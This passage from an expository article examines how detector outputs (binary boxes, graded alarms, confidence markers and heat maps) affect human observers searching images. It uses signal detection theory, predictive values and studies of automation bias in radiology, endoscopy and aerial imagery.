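# Display design of machine detection cues: boxes, graded alarms and heat maps

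## What a detection cue is and how its effect is measured

A detection cue is any signal from a machine detector that alerts a human observer to a possible target in an image, or to its location. For example, hospitals use such detectors to look for tumours in mammograms, airports to look for knives in X-ray images of baggage, and armed forces to look for missile launchers in aerial and satellite pictures. In each case, software scores the image and a person makes the decision. The display designer chooses how much of the scoring that person sees. Researchers who compare displays mostly want to know whether observers keep using their own judgment or accept marks by reflex, and whether they still search the unmarked parts of the image.

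### One set of scores, several displays

Suppose a detector searches an aerial photograph of a farm for military trucks. The photograph is divided into small tiles, and the detector gives each tile a detector score, which is higher when a target seems more likely. A truck under some trees scores 0.92, a shed 0.61, a stack of hay bales 0.35, and everything else close to zero.

With binary marks, the software draws the same box around the truck and the shed because both score above a threshold, such as 0.50. A likelihood alarm gives a single warning for the whole photograph, graded in three or more levels, so the analyst might read "target likely" without learning where to look. Confidence-coded markers sit on the truck and the shed and show each score by colour, size or label, perhaps red for the truck and yellow for the shed. A score map shades every tile according to its score, so the hay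 bales are faintly shaded too. Soft highlighting does the same by changing the photograph's brightness or saturation. An on-request display leaves the photograph unmarked until the analyst clicks on an object such as the shed, then shows its score, 0.61.

An explanation map shows which pixels influenced a classifier's decision about an image. Those pixels need not be where the target is. For example, the classifier might have responded to tyre tracks in a field. Explanation maps are easy to confuse with score maps because both are heat maps.

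The boxes, alarms, markers and score map are all based on the same scores, but they show the analyst different amounts of that information. A box looks the same whether the score is 0.92 or 0.61. The graded formats show the difference, but a score of 0.61 means a 61% chance of a truck only if the detector is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

### Hits, false alarms and the observer's criterion

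Psychologists measure performance on such tasks with signal detection theory, which distinguishes an observer's ability to tell targets from everything else and their readiness to say "yes". NYU's lecture notes *Signal Detection Theory* introduce it with a radiologist who looks for a tumour in a CT scan. If the tumour is there, "yes" is a hit and "no" is a miss. If there is no tumour, "yes" is a false alarm and "no" is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of images with a target that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate is the share of images without a target that get a "yes".

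The theory assumes that every image gives the observer some amount of evidence, and that the observer says "yes" when the evidence exceeds a personal cut-off, the criterion. Images with a target give more evidence on average, but the two bell-shaped distributions overlap, so any cut-off lets some errors through. The sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two distributions in standard deviations:

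d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion to a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. An observer who cannot tell targets from non-targets has a d′ of 0. Researchers usually express the criterion as c, which is minus half the sum of z(hit rate) and z(false-alarm rate). It is 0 for an observer with no bias toward either answer, negative for one who says "yes" on weak evidence and positive for one who requires strong evidence.

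Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through a case with a hit rate of 93.32% and a false-alarm rate of 30.85%. The z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 2.0 and c is −0.5. If the same observer becomes more cautious and raises the criterion by one standard deviation, the hit rate falls to 69.15% and the false-alarm rate to 6.68%. c rises to +0.5, but d′ is still 2.0. If half the images contain a target, the observer is right 81% of the time with either criterion, but misses 7% of the targets with the lower criterion and 31% with the higher one.

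AUC, the area under the curve, measures performance without relying on a single criterion. The researcher asks observers to rate how sure they are, often on a scale of about six steps, and treats each step as a cut-off. Each cut-off gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, and these pairs trace a curve. The area under it runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1.0 for perfect separation. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen target image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without a target, which *Observer-Usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric* (2025) gives as a formula. A d′ of 2.0 corresponds to an AUC of 0.92.

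As Stanislaw and Todorov point out, d′ is independent of the criterion only if both distributions are normal and equally wide, and yes/no answers are not enough to check this. An observer who finds every target has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. This happens easily in a test with ten targets, and researchers then have to adjust the counts. A common fix adds 0.5 to the hits and 1 to the number of target images, and does the same for false alarms and target-free images. AUC barely distinguishes one condition from another once observers are nearly perfect, so a test on easy images may show no difference between two displays that would differ on hard ones.

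### Why a good detector can produce mostly wrong marks

Hit rate and false-alarm rate describe the detector, but an observer looking at a marked image needs to know how likely the mark is to be correct. This probability is the positive predictive value, the share of marks or alarms that are correct. The negative predictive value is the share of unmarked places that hold no target. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, stress that both values depend on the base rate of the event as well as on the detector. For images, this rate is the prevalence, the share of images or places that contain a target.

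Suppose 10 tiles out of 1,000 hold a target, and a detector catches 90% of the targets and wrongly marks 5% of the other tiles. It marks 9 targets and about 50 of the 990 empty tiles. The analyst therefore gets about 59 marks, of which 9 are right, a positive predictive value of about 15%. Of the roughly 941 unmarked tiles, one holds a target, so the negative predictive value is about 99.9%.

By the usual standards this is a strong detector, with a d′ of 2.9. Its marks are mostly wrong because there are 99 empty tiles for every target. Changing only the prevalence gives very different marks:

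| Tiles with a target, per 1,000 | Correct marks | False marks | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% | 90.5% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% | 98.8% |
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% | 99.9% |
| 1 | about 1 | about 50 | 2% | 99.99% |

When 1 in 100 images contains a target, a mark that is wrong 85% of the time still raises the chance of a target to about 15 in 100, and the absence of a mark lowers it to about 1 in 940. If an experimenter puts targets in half of the images, most marks are correct and observers have good reason to trust them. The same observers would find the marks much less reliable where targets are rare.

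False marks also reduce the observer's performance. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) describes an earlier experiment with synthetic aperture radar, which builds detailed images from the radar echoes received by a moving aircraft or satellite. Operators designated the target correctly with a probability of 0.67 without a cue, 0.90 when the detector produced one false mark per image, and 0.67 when it produced three.

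Scarce targets also seem to make the human's task harder. In *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation*, Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman (2024) asked people to find and outline small solar panels in aerial images. The annotators did worse in areas where panels were scarce. They worked without machine marks, so the result concerns human search in general.

### Compliance, reliance and automation bias

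An observer can depend on a detector in two ways, and Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, gave them separate names. Compliance is acting on a cue when there is one. Reliance is trusting that nothing is there when there is no cue. An analyst who reports the shed because it has a box around it is complying, and one who skips the unmarked half of the photograph is relying. (Writers on AI advice often use "reliance" more loosely, for following a machine's recommendation of any kind.)

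Meyer expected false alarms mainly to reduce compliance and misses mainly to reduce reliance. Manzey and colleagues note that some later experiments support this, while in others false alarms reduced both. In four laboratory experiments with 256 participants in all, they varied the positive predictive value of an alarm from 0.1 to 0.9. When participants could not check an alarm and at most half of the alarms were correct, most participants ignored a substantial number of them, which is known as the "cry-wolf" effect. The effect was much smaller when participants could check the alarm against other data, though the workload from other tasks affected how they responded. People searching images can usually check an alarm by looking at the marked place, but each look takes time.

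Compliance and reliance are not faults in themselves. Accepting marks is sensible if they are nearly always right. Automation bias is the harmful case, in which a person follows the machine's output although their own examination of the evidence would have shown it to be wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed it together with complacency, which is reduced attention to an automated task when manual tasks compete for the operator's attention.

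Automation bias is hard to demonstrate because its definition depends on what the analyst would have done without the cue. An analyst who accepts the false mark on the shed may simply think the shed looks like a truck. To show bias, an experimenter needs to know how the same analyst, or a comparable group, judges the shed without the mark.

### What overall accuracy leaves out

In the example of the 1,000 tiles, one analyst accepts a single false mark and gets everything else right. Another rejects every false mark but overlooks the one target that the detector missed. Both are right on 99.9% of the tiles. Accepting the false mark is an error of compliance and overlooking the unmarked target is an error of reliance, and a remedy for one would do little for the other. The difference appears only if the experimenter reports results separately for correct marks, false marks, unmarked targets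 and unmarked empty tiles. About 940 of the 1,000 tiles are unmarked and empty, so they dominate overall accuracy. An analyst who never reported a target would be right on 99% of the tiles, while the detector is right on only 95%.

Counting how often people follow the machine is not enough to measure a cue's effect either. Suppose a machine gives correct yes-or-no advice on two images out of three, and an observer follows it on two out of three. If the observer overrides only the wrong advice, all three decisions are correct. If the observer follows the wrong advice and overrides one piece of correct advice, only one decision is correct. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) uses these proportions to show that the same rate of following can occur with any accuracy from 33.3% to 100%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring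 AI Reliance* (2024) separates the causes of loss by comparing each person with an ideal decision-maker who accepts the same share of recommendations but picks the best occasions for doing so. The gap between the two is loss from following the machine on the wrong cases, and any remaining loss comes from following it too often or too seldom. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, also finds that the traditional focus on final accuracy misses much of users' behaviour.

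A display can also change the criterion without changing accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 members of the public word puzzles asking them to judge whether a theme was present among 16 words. One group worked alone. Three groups saw a yes-or-no recommendation prepared with the language model GPT-4 and set to be right 70% of the time. One of these groups saw only the recommendation, one also saw an explanation, and one also had a tool for exploring alternatives. A fifth group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but got no recommendation. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups. Compared with the group that worked alone, the criterion was 0.19 to 0.34 lower in the three groups with recommendations and not significantly different in the group that only explored.

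Benk and Miller regard the lower criterion as a hidden bias. That reading is questionable, because the group that worked alone was very reluctant to say "yes" (its criterion was around 1.2), so the recommendations moved people towards neutral. A recommendation is also evidence, and someone who weighs it properly should need less evidence from the puzzle itself. The experiment does establish that a comparison of accuracy would have missed the change. It used word puzzles, so it leaves open whether the same shift occurs when people search images.

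Even d′ can be misleading when it is averaged over good and bad cues. See and colleagues showed 12 observers radar images that each contained a missile launcher and two support vehicles, with and without four cue boxes. Overall, the boxes made observers more confident but left accuracy, d′ and speed unchanged. But observers did best when most of the boxes lay on vehicles, and they did worse than with no boxes when all four were false alarms.

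### Who took part in the experiments

Most experiments on detection cues tested radiologists or novices, and the novices were often students searching artificial displays. Few tested imagery analysts, who search aerial and satellite pictures for a living. Radiologists are experts too, but they know roughly what a normal breast or lung looks like, while an analyst has no such template for a stretch of countryside. Novices may trust a cue more than a professional would, or benefit less from it.

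Studies of analysts often address a related question rather than the effect of detection cues. Ewing, Redding and Kettler (2007), in *Human target detection performance using synthetic-aperture radar imagery in a quasi-operational context*, plotted image analysts' hit rates against their false-alarm rates to measure the effects of target contrast and background clutter. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports d′ and criterion for intelligence analysts telling AI-generated images from real ones, before and after a training session. The training raised d′ by 0.36 and did not significantly shift the criterion.

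In *An Examination of SAR Image Interpretation Aids* (Setter, Marciano and colleagues, 2008), 25 expert analysts with a military background examined 72 radar images, each with 10 to 18 vehicles. A detector had marked some of the vehicles with a red ellipse. It found about 80% of the targets, and about 80% of its marks were reliable. The experimenters tracked the eyes of nine analysts in a shorter version of the task. These analysts looked longer and more often at marked vehicles, and they never examined about 6% of the vehicles, although they were told to examine all of them. Every image had marks because the experiment compared magnifying tools and a reference window, so it cannot show how many vehicles the same analysts would have skipped without a detector.

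## Boxes and single marks: from threshold to acceptance

The red ellipses in the vehicle study by Setter and colleagues were binary marks. To produce such marks, the software proposes candidate regions, removes duplicates, discards those with low scores and outlines the rest.

### From candidate regions to single boxes

A typical neural-network detector proposes hundreds or thousands of rectangles that might contain something. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) describes a design that then scores each rectangle separately for every class of target. With 1,000 rectangles and three classes, such as truck, tractor and missile launcher, one photograph yields 3,000 scored boxes.

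Many of these boxes are duplicates, because every rectangle that covers most of a truck gets a high score. The usual remedy is non-maximum suppression, in which the software keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains. It measures overlap as intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If two boxes of 40 by 20 pixels surround the same truck and one lies 10 pixels to the right of the other, they share 600 pixels and together cover 1,000, so the overlap is 0.6. With a limit of 0.5, the software keeps the box that scored 0.94 and deletes the one that scored 0.90. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) works through a small face detector in which 60 boxes score above the threshold. Suppression leaves two, one centred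 exactly on a face and the other within a couple of pixels of one.

The procedure can delete real targets that stand close together. If two trucks park diagonally side by side, the upright boxes around them can also overlap by 0.6, and the software deletes one of the trucks. A higher limit would keep both but leave duplicates elsewhere. *Order Matters* (2026) measures this trade-off on CrowdHuman, a set of photographs of dense crowds, using average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many targets a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right. A limit of 0.7 lowered average precision by 0.1 to 0.3 points, and limits of 0.8 or 0.9 raised it by about 0.1 to 0.2. These differences are small on average, but an analyst counting parked vehicles would care about each one deleted.

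*Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) describes both the classical procedure and a softer version, which lowers the score of an overlapping box instead of deleting it. In a simple form, the software multiplies the score by one minus the overlap, so the box that scored 0.90 drops to 0.36. The new score no longer measures how much the rectangle looks like a truck, which matters if the display later shows scores to the analyst. Some newer detectors avoid this problem. *Learned Non-Maximum Suppression for 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes a family, starting with a detector called DETR, that learns in training to match each object with one box, so the software only has to pick the boxes with the highest scores.

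### What the threshold hides

Suppose five candidates remain in another photograph of the farm after the software has removed the duplicates. The scores are invented:

| Candidate | Detector score | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck in an open field | 0.94 | box | box |
| Shed | 0.58 | box | box |
| Truck under trees | 0.49 | nothing | box |
| Stack of hay bales | 0.34 | nothing | box |
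| Edge of a pond | 0.12 | nothing | nothing |

At a threshold of 0.50 the analyst sees two boxes, one of them correct, and at 0.30 sees four, two of them correct. Lowering the threshold marks the second truck but also adds a false mark. It does not improve the detector's ability to tell trucks from hay bales, because a threshold is the machine's equivalent of a human observer's criterion.

The boxes around the first truck and the shed again look the same. At a threshold of 0.50, the shed gets a box and the truck under the trees gets none, although their scores differ by only 0.09. The display also doesn't distinguish that truck from the pond, which the detector gave a very low score.

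Developers often choose the threshold by convention. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) cites Kuzucu and colleagues, who point out that the choice is not trivial and that common evaluations fix it at values such as 0.3 or 0.5. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) offers a more principled method. The user chooses which error to limit, such as the share of targets missed, and the method uses labelled images to set a threshold with a statistical guarantee on that error. Such guarantees normally hold only while new images resemble the labelled ones, so they would not cover a detector tuned on summer photographs and then used in snow.

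### Why raw scores are poor probabilities

A score of 0.58, like the shed's, seldom means a 58% chance that the object is a truck. Guo and colleagues concluded that deep networks are systematically overconfident, according to *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026). *Beyond Classification* (2023) describes modern object detectors as intrinsically miscalibrated.

Part of the reason is training, which rewards a network for scores close to 1 on targets and close to 0 on everything else. Once the network gets nearly all its training images right, it can still improve its result by making the scores more extreme. It then gives equally extreme scores to new images, on which it makes more mistakes. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* points out that a detector's confidence is also mixed up with how well the box fits the object and with the fact that background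 far outnumbers targets.

To measure calibration, researchers group detections by score and count how many in each group match a real object, as *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) explains. If 200 boxes have an average score of 0.85 and 120 of them contain a target, 60% are correct and the scores are on average 25 percentage points too high. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of boxes in each group.

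That average can be misleading because detectors produce many boxes with scores near zero, a drawback listed in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). If 9,000 such boxes with almost no gap are added to the 200 above, the error falls to about 0.5%, although every box a person would see is still overrated by 25 points. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), Kuzucu and colleagues address this by evaluating only detections that pass the threshold.

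Developers can correct the scores after training, using labelled images that the network has not learned from. Three methods are common:

- Temperature scaling divides the network's internal output by one number, T, before converting it to a score. With T = 2, a score of 0.94 becomes 0.80, 0.58 becomes 0.54 and 0.12 becomes 0.27.
- Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + exp(as + b)), where s is the raw score and a and b are the two numbers to be found.
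- Isotonic regression fits a staircase that may rise or stay level but never fall, so each range of raw scores gets its own corrected value.

*Labels in Extremes* (2024) recommends Platt scaling when labelled images are scarce, because isotonic regression is flexible enough to overfit a small sample. With enough data, that flexibility helps. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, correction after training drastically reduced calibration error for every detector and dataset, and isotonic regression did better than Platt scaling.

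Calibration almost never changes the order of the scores, although isotonic regression can produce ties. If the developer moves the threshold along with the scores, the same boxes appear. Calibration therefore matters mainly to people who see a percentage or a colour rather than only boxes.

Even a well-calibrated score can mislead in actual use. Suppose a developer corrects the scores on a set in which half the candidates are targets, so that 0.94 really means 94%. If only 1 candidate in 100 is a target in actual use, and nothing else changes, the same score means about 14%. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* reports that isotonic regression improved calibration on street scenes with artificial fog, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. Calibration also can't help when the detector produces no box for a target, because there is no score to correct.

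### Drawing the mark

A box has real advantages over subtler displays. Its four coordinates fix a place and an extent, so an analyst can count boxes, measure them and check each one against the picture. Reading it takes little time, since there is no colour scale to interpret and the outline is either there or not. It also leaves the pixels inside uncovered, whereas a heat map tints the very pixels that the analyst needs to judge. (How the two compare on satellite images is a matter for the section on score maps.)

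A box marks a location exactly only if it fits well. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, suspect that some radiologists dismissed correct boxes because these were too large or too small to draw attention to the tumour. Some products use symbols instead of boxes. Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, studied software that put an asterisk on a suspected mass and a triangle on suspected calcifications, which are small calcium deposits. The symbols appeared on a reduced copy of the mammogram on a separate screen. This leaves the original image unmarked, but the reader has to find the same location on it.

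An outline also adds contours next to the object the observer is trying to recognise. Objects are harder to identify when other shapes lie close to them, an effect called crowding, and a tight box around a small, faint target may well cause it. One experiment tested this on photographs from wildlife camera traps, with boxes from MegaDetector, a general-purpose animal detector. Padding, an empty margin between the animal and the outline, improved performance when the animals were hard to see. The experiment also compared a coloured outline with blurring everything outside the box, and both directed attention effectively.

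Padding a box is easy, and the experiment gives some reason to do it for faint targets. But the detector had already found the animals, so the result applies more to recognizing a target at a marked place than to searching for one. Wider boxes would also overlap in a crowded vehicle park.

### False marks that people accept

A false mark points the observer to something that resembles a target closely enough to pass the detector's threshold. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested how radiologists respond to such marks. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery, and the false marks in this study fell on harmless loops, widenings and small branches. Nine radiologists each read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software's marks and once without. Ten of the scans had at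 least one false mark. For each stretch of artery, readers rated an aneurysm as "certainly not present", "likely not present", "likely present" or "certainly present".

The three inexperienced readers, residents with a year or less of neuroradiology, rated the falsely marked places "certainly not present" in 19 of 30 cases without the marks and in 7 of 30 with them. Their recommendations for a follow-up MRI scan at these places rose from 9 to 21. Three board-certified radiologists with more experience gave the "certainly not present" rating in 18 cases without the marks and 14 with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Three very experienced neuroradiologists gave it in 19 of 30 cases both with and without the marks.

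This is better evidence of automation bias than most studies provide, because the same reader had judged the same place without the mark. Most of the ratings that rose had initially been confident. But a mark is evidence, and moving from "certainly not" to "likely not" is a mild response to it. The study design also encouraged readers to trust the marks. Before the first session, the experimenters showed them five cases in which every mark was correct and told them to look at the marks before the original images. With three readers per group, the differences between experience levels are only suggestive.

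The inexperienced readers also gained from the marks. Their sensitivity rose from 0.69 to 1.00, while their specificity (the share of patients without an aneurysm whom they correctly cleared) fell from 0.81 to 0.66, which was not a statistically significant drop. The researchers had selected the scans so that half had false marks. In practice about 2% of people have an aneurysm, and Kim and colleagues estimate that at this rate about one in nine of the software's findings would be real. Two radiologists also said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding they personally doubted, because of possible legal consequences.

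In mammography, specialists reject most false marks. Gilbert and colleagues had eight experienced readers at two British screening centres re-read old mammograms, first alone and then with the software's marks. Among 861 women without cancer, the software had marked the mammograms of 555. Readers chose to recall 7% of these women for further tests, against 2% of the women without marks. The marks may not have caused this difference, because software tends to mark ambiguous tissue that would worry a radiologist anyway.

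Sossavi and colleagues found much more acceptance of false marks. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms of 220 women after a first reader, either software or another radiologist, had marked suspicious places with identical boxes. In 394 readings the first reader had wrongly called a breast suspicious, and the second reader agreed in 201 of them, about half. Radiologists corrected 63% of the software's false boxes on large calcifications (29 of 46), 46% of those on microcalcifications (81 of 177) and 21% of those on benign masses (9 of 42). A benign mass can look very like a cancer, so the image gives the reader little reason to overrule the box.

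The source of a box also mattered. When the first read was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that read came from the software as if it came from a colleague. Telling radiologists who the first reader was raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. Sossavi and colleagues take this as evidence against the usual worry about automation bias. That seems too generous, because the four second readers never judged these mammograms without access to the first reader's marks, and they could have agreed with half the false calls because the marked areas looked like cancer, because they deferred to the first reader, or both. The results do suggest that people can defer to a box for reasons unrelated to whether a machine drew it.

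### Correct marks that people ignore

Radiologists have ignored correct marks, though debates about automation focus mostly on people accepting false ones. Much of the evidence comes from CADET II, a British trial that compared one mammogram reader using computer-aided detection with two readers working without it. *Mammography CAD recalls baffle CADET II researchers* (2009), an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an early analysis of 28,204 women presented by Fiona Gilbert. The software had marked 80% of the 227 cancers, and the single reader did not recall 12% of the cases with correct marks. Two readers without the software caught 29 cancers that the single reader missed, and the software had correctly marked 68% of those.

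A later analysis of 201 cancers with data on marks examined possible explanations. The single reader recalled 160 and ignored 16 that the software had marked correctly, AuntMinnie reported. Breast density, tumour size, and the size and number of the marks had no effect on these decisions. Readers ignored 6 of 117 marked masses, 5 of 48 groups of microcalcifications and 4 of 7 distortions of the breast tissue, though seven cases are too few for a firm rate. The clearest difference was for subtle cancers, of which readers ignored 12 of 31.

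Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver (2012), in *Clinically missed cancer*, found a much higher figure. Eight radiologists read 300 mammographic examinations with and without computer marks. In 66 of the examinations, a radiologist had missed a cancer in ordinary practice. According to the paper's corrected abstract, the eight readers failed to recognise a correct mark in 71% of the missed cancer cases. The marks still raised sensitivity by 9.9%, but they also raised the rate at which radiologists called women back by 12.1%. A combined measure of detection and false calls rose from 0.641 to 0.659, just short of statistical significance.

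The 71% and the 12% do not conflict. A reader would have recalled most of the cancers in CADET II without help, and these count as accepted marks. Nishikawa and colleagues chose cancers that a radiologist had already overlooked, where a mark can change the outcome. Readers also dismissed marks on difficult targets in other studies. In *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography*, six readers dismissed 32 of 192 correct marks on chest X-rays (17%), and 25 of the 32 were on nodules of low or very low conspicuity. Sossavi and colleagues count 13 correct boxes that radiologists dismissed, mostly on small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm. The acceptance rate can therefore be high over all targets but low on the targets for which people need the detector.

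A mammogram normally includes two X-ray views of each breast. In a 2006 conference presentation, Nishikawa reported that radiologists were twice as likely to reject a correct mark when they could see the finding in both views but the software had marked only one (*Radiologists prove hasty in dismissing breast CAD*, Diagnostic Imaging). They seem to have treated the missing mark as evidence against cancer. With a binary mark, that evidence can be worthless. If the finding scored 0.52 in one view and 0.48 in the other, a threshold of 0.50 would mark only the first, and the views would appear to disagree even though their scores were nearly the same.

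Less experienced radiologists ignored fewer correct marks, according to Health Imaging's *AJR*, a news report on the 2012 study. The mammographer Stamatia Destounis told AuntMinnie's *Ignoring breast CAD detections cuts sensitivity* that novices believe the marks, whereas experts make up their minds before they switch the software on. Experts have little reason to change this habit, because the software rarely marks a cancer that the radiologist missed, and false marks are common. Nishikawa and colleagues estimated that a radiologist who recognises only a third of the correct marks may need to read several thousand screening mammograms before finding the software useful.

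### Many false marks and the reader's time

If most marks are false, readers might stop looking at them. Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues (2020) suspected from their own clinical work that radiologists disregard marks when there are many. In *Interpretation time for screening mammography*, they used the records of 1,832 mammograms that ten radiologists had read at weekends, and measured reading time as the interval between one signed report and the next. The mammograms had between 0 and 17 marks, with a median of 2.

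Each additional mark was associated with a 4.35% longer reading time, after adjusting for the number of images, the radiologist's assessment and breast density. A mammogram that takes 120 seconds to read with no marks would take about 125 seconds with one and about 148 with five. Radiologists were apparently still checking the marks, contrary to the hypothesis. However, the records don't show whether they spent the extra time on the marks, and mammograms that attract many marks may simply be harder to read. Few mammograms had many marks, so the study provides little evidence about how many it would take for radiologists to stop checking them.

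Reading time instead fell with boxes in a study of capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a camera that films the small intestine. Miyazono, Umeno and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, set their detector's threshold at 0.1 so that it would miss as little as possible. Over 249 videos it drew 365,959 boxes, about 1,470 per video, and 63.4% of them did not mark a confirmed lesion. Two endoscopists each read about half the videos with boxes and the other half without. The mean reading time was 17.9 minutes without boxes and 13.7 minutes with them, and the share of lesions found rose from 86.4% to 98.8% with boxes.

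The aneurysm software that Kim and colleagues tested also saved time, about 24% on average, despite false marks in half the scans. The order of work probably explains this. The aneurysm readers saw the marks first, and the endoscopists saw them while watching the video, so a mark could shorten the search. In one of the earlier mammography studies that Schwartz and colleagues cite, radiologists read the images before going through the marks, which lengthened the reading by 19%. Schwartz and colleagues also compared mammograms with more and fewer marks, but that comparison doesn't show whether software saves time overall. In *Evaluating a tandem human-machine approach to labelling of wildlife* (Clarfeld, Sirén and colleagues, 2023), six people labelled camera-trap photographs. Boxes made labelling more efficient, but false and missing boxes could make it slower than working without the detector.

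The endoscopy result does not show that observers in general can tolerate 63% false boxes. Both readers had more than five years' experience with capsule videos, and Miyazono and colleagues suggest that they quickly dismissed false boxes by checking the shape and the neighbouring frames. An analyst with a single satellite photograph has no neighbouring frames to check. Each box was also labelled with its confidence score, which the readers could have used to decide which boxes to check again. In saving time, the readers may also have overlooked lesions outside the boxes, since every lesion they recorded with the detector's help already had a box around it.

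The team ran the detector at only one threshold. A higher threshold would have removed many of the 231,898 false boxes, but the study does not show how many more lesions the detector would have missed.

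## What happens to the parts of an image that carry no mark

As the example of the 1,000 tiles showed, an unmarked place is less likely to hold a target than it was before the software ran, so an analyst can reasonably spend less time on it. But the analyst may search too little and overlook a target, or see one and dismiss it because it has no box.

### Why a missing mark justifies less searching

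In a set of 1,000 tiles with 10 targets, the detector left 10% of the targets and 95% of the empty tiles unmarked, so the odds that an unmarked tile held a target were roughly a tenth of the odds for any tile in the set.

Suppose the analyst needs two seconds per tile and recognises every target on sight. The 59 marked tiles take about two minutes and hold nine targets. The unmarked tiles take about half an hour and hold one. The table compares this case with three others:

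| Situation | Unmarked tiles | Targets among them | Search time per target found there |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector, 10 targets | 1,000 | 10 | 3 min 20 s |
| Detector marks 90% of 10 targets | about 941 | 1 | about 31 min |
| Detector marks 50% of 10 targets | about 945 | 5 | about 6 min |
| Detector marks 90% of 100 targets | 865 | 10 | about 3 min |

In the second row, searching the unmarked tiles is worthwhile only if finding one more target justifies half an hour of the analyst's time, which may well be true for a missile launcher but probably isn't for a parked tractor. In the last row, searching the unmarked tiles finds about as many targets for the time spent as searching a photograph with few targets and no detector. An analyst who got used to skipping unmarked tiles under the conditions in the second row would miss ten targets under those in the last row.

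The display looks much the same in all these cases, so the analyst needs another source for the prevalence and the detector's miss rate, either of which can change without warning.

A cue can save a lot of search time. Warden, Wickens and colleagues use a standard model in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, in which people inspect objects one by one and find the target, on average, halfway through. The search takes a + nT/2 seconds, where n is the number of other objects, T is the time to check one of them, and a is the time to confirm the target and respond. A perfect cue reduces this to a + T. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, people looked for objects around a room, and one type of perfect cue cut the search from 10 seconds to 5.

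### Marks draw attention away from their surroundings

Observers also neglect unmarked areas when they have no good reason to. Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel (1993), in *Perceptual enhancement of tumor targets in chest X-ray images*, showed radiology residents chest X-rays with faint simulated tumours. Two short lines on a blank screen first indicated where to look. The X-ray then appeared for a fifth of a second, too short for an eye movement. In half of the trials, a circle surrounded the indicated region.

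In the last of five experiments, some X-rays had a second tumour just outside the region. Four residents had to say whether there was a tumour inside the region and whether there was one in the zone around it. They knew that each zone had a 50% chance of containing a tumour, regardless of whether the other zone had one. The circle therefore gave no evidence about the outer zone.

| | Without circle | With circle |
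|---|---|---|
| Tumours inside the region reported | 59% | 81% |
| False reports inside the region | 44% | 36% |
| Tumours outside the region reported | 35% | 18% |
| False reports outside the region | 16% | 15% |

The circle halved the share of tumours outside it that the residents reported, but false reports there barely changed. These rates correspond to a fall in d′ from about 0.6 to about 0.1. The AUC for the outer zone also fell, from 0.62 to 0.56, but with only four residents the difference was not statistically significant.

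Another of the experiments suggests why this happens. Ten residents saw X-rays from which the experimenters had removed half or three quarters of the image outside the region. Without a circle, removing three quarters of the surroundings improved performance almost to the level reached with one. Removing the surroundings made no significant difference when the circle was present. The circle seems to have led residents to ignore the surroundings, which helps when these contain only distracting ribs and blood vessels.

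The brief display limits how far these results apply to ordinary reading, because a radiologist with fifteen seconds can look inside the circle and then outside it. In a separate experiment with longer viewing, the residents' gaze was less spread out when the circle was present, but that experiment did not test detection of tumours outside it.

Warden and colleagues describe a similar effect in soldiers who wore a see-through display with an arrow pointing to suspected enemies. The arrow was right 85% of the time. The see-through display helped more than a hand-held one when the arrow was right and did more harm when it pointed to a non-target. The soldiers also detected fewer of the other serious threats, which had no cue.

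### How detector quality affects unmarked targets

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, tracked the eyes of 47 people with no medical training as they searched for a target hidden in visual noise. Some had an aid that marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors. In the first experiment, the aid showed where a target might be. Observers with the aid performed better overall, but they missed unmarked targets more often than observers without it missed equivalent targets, and they looked at less of the image.

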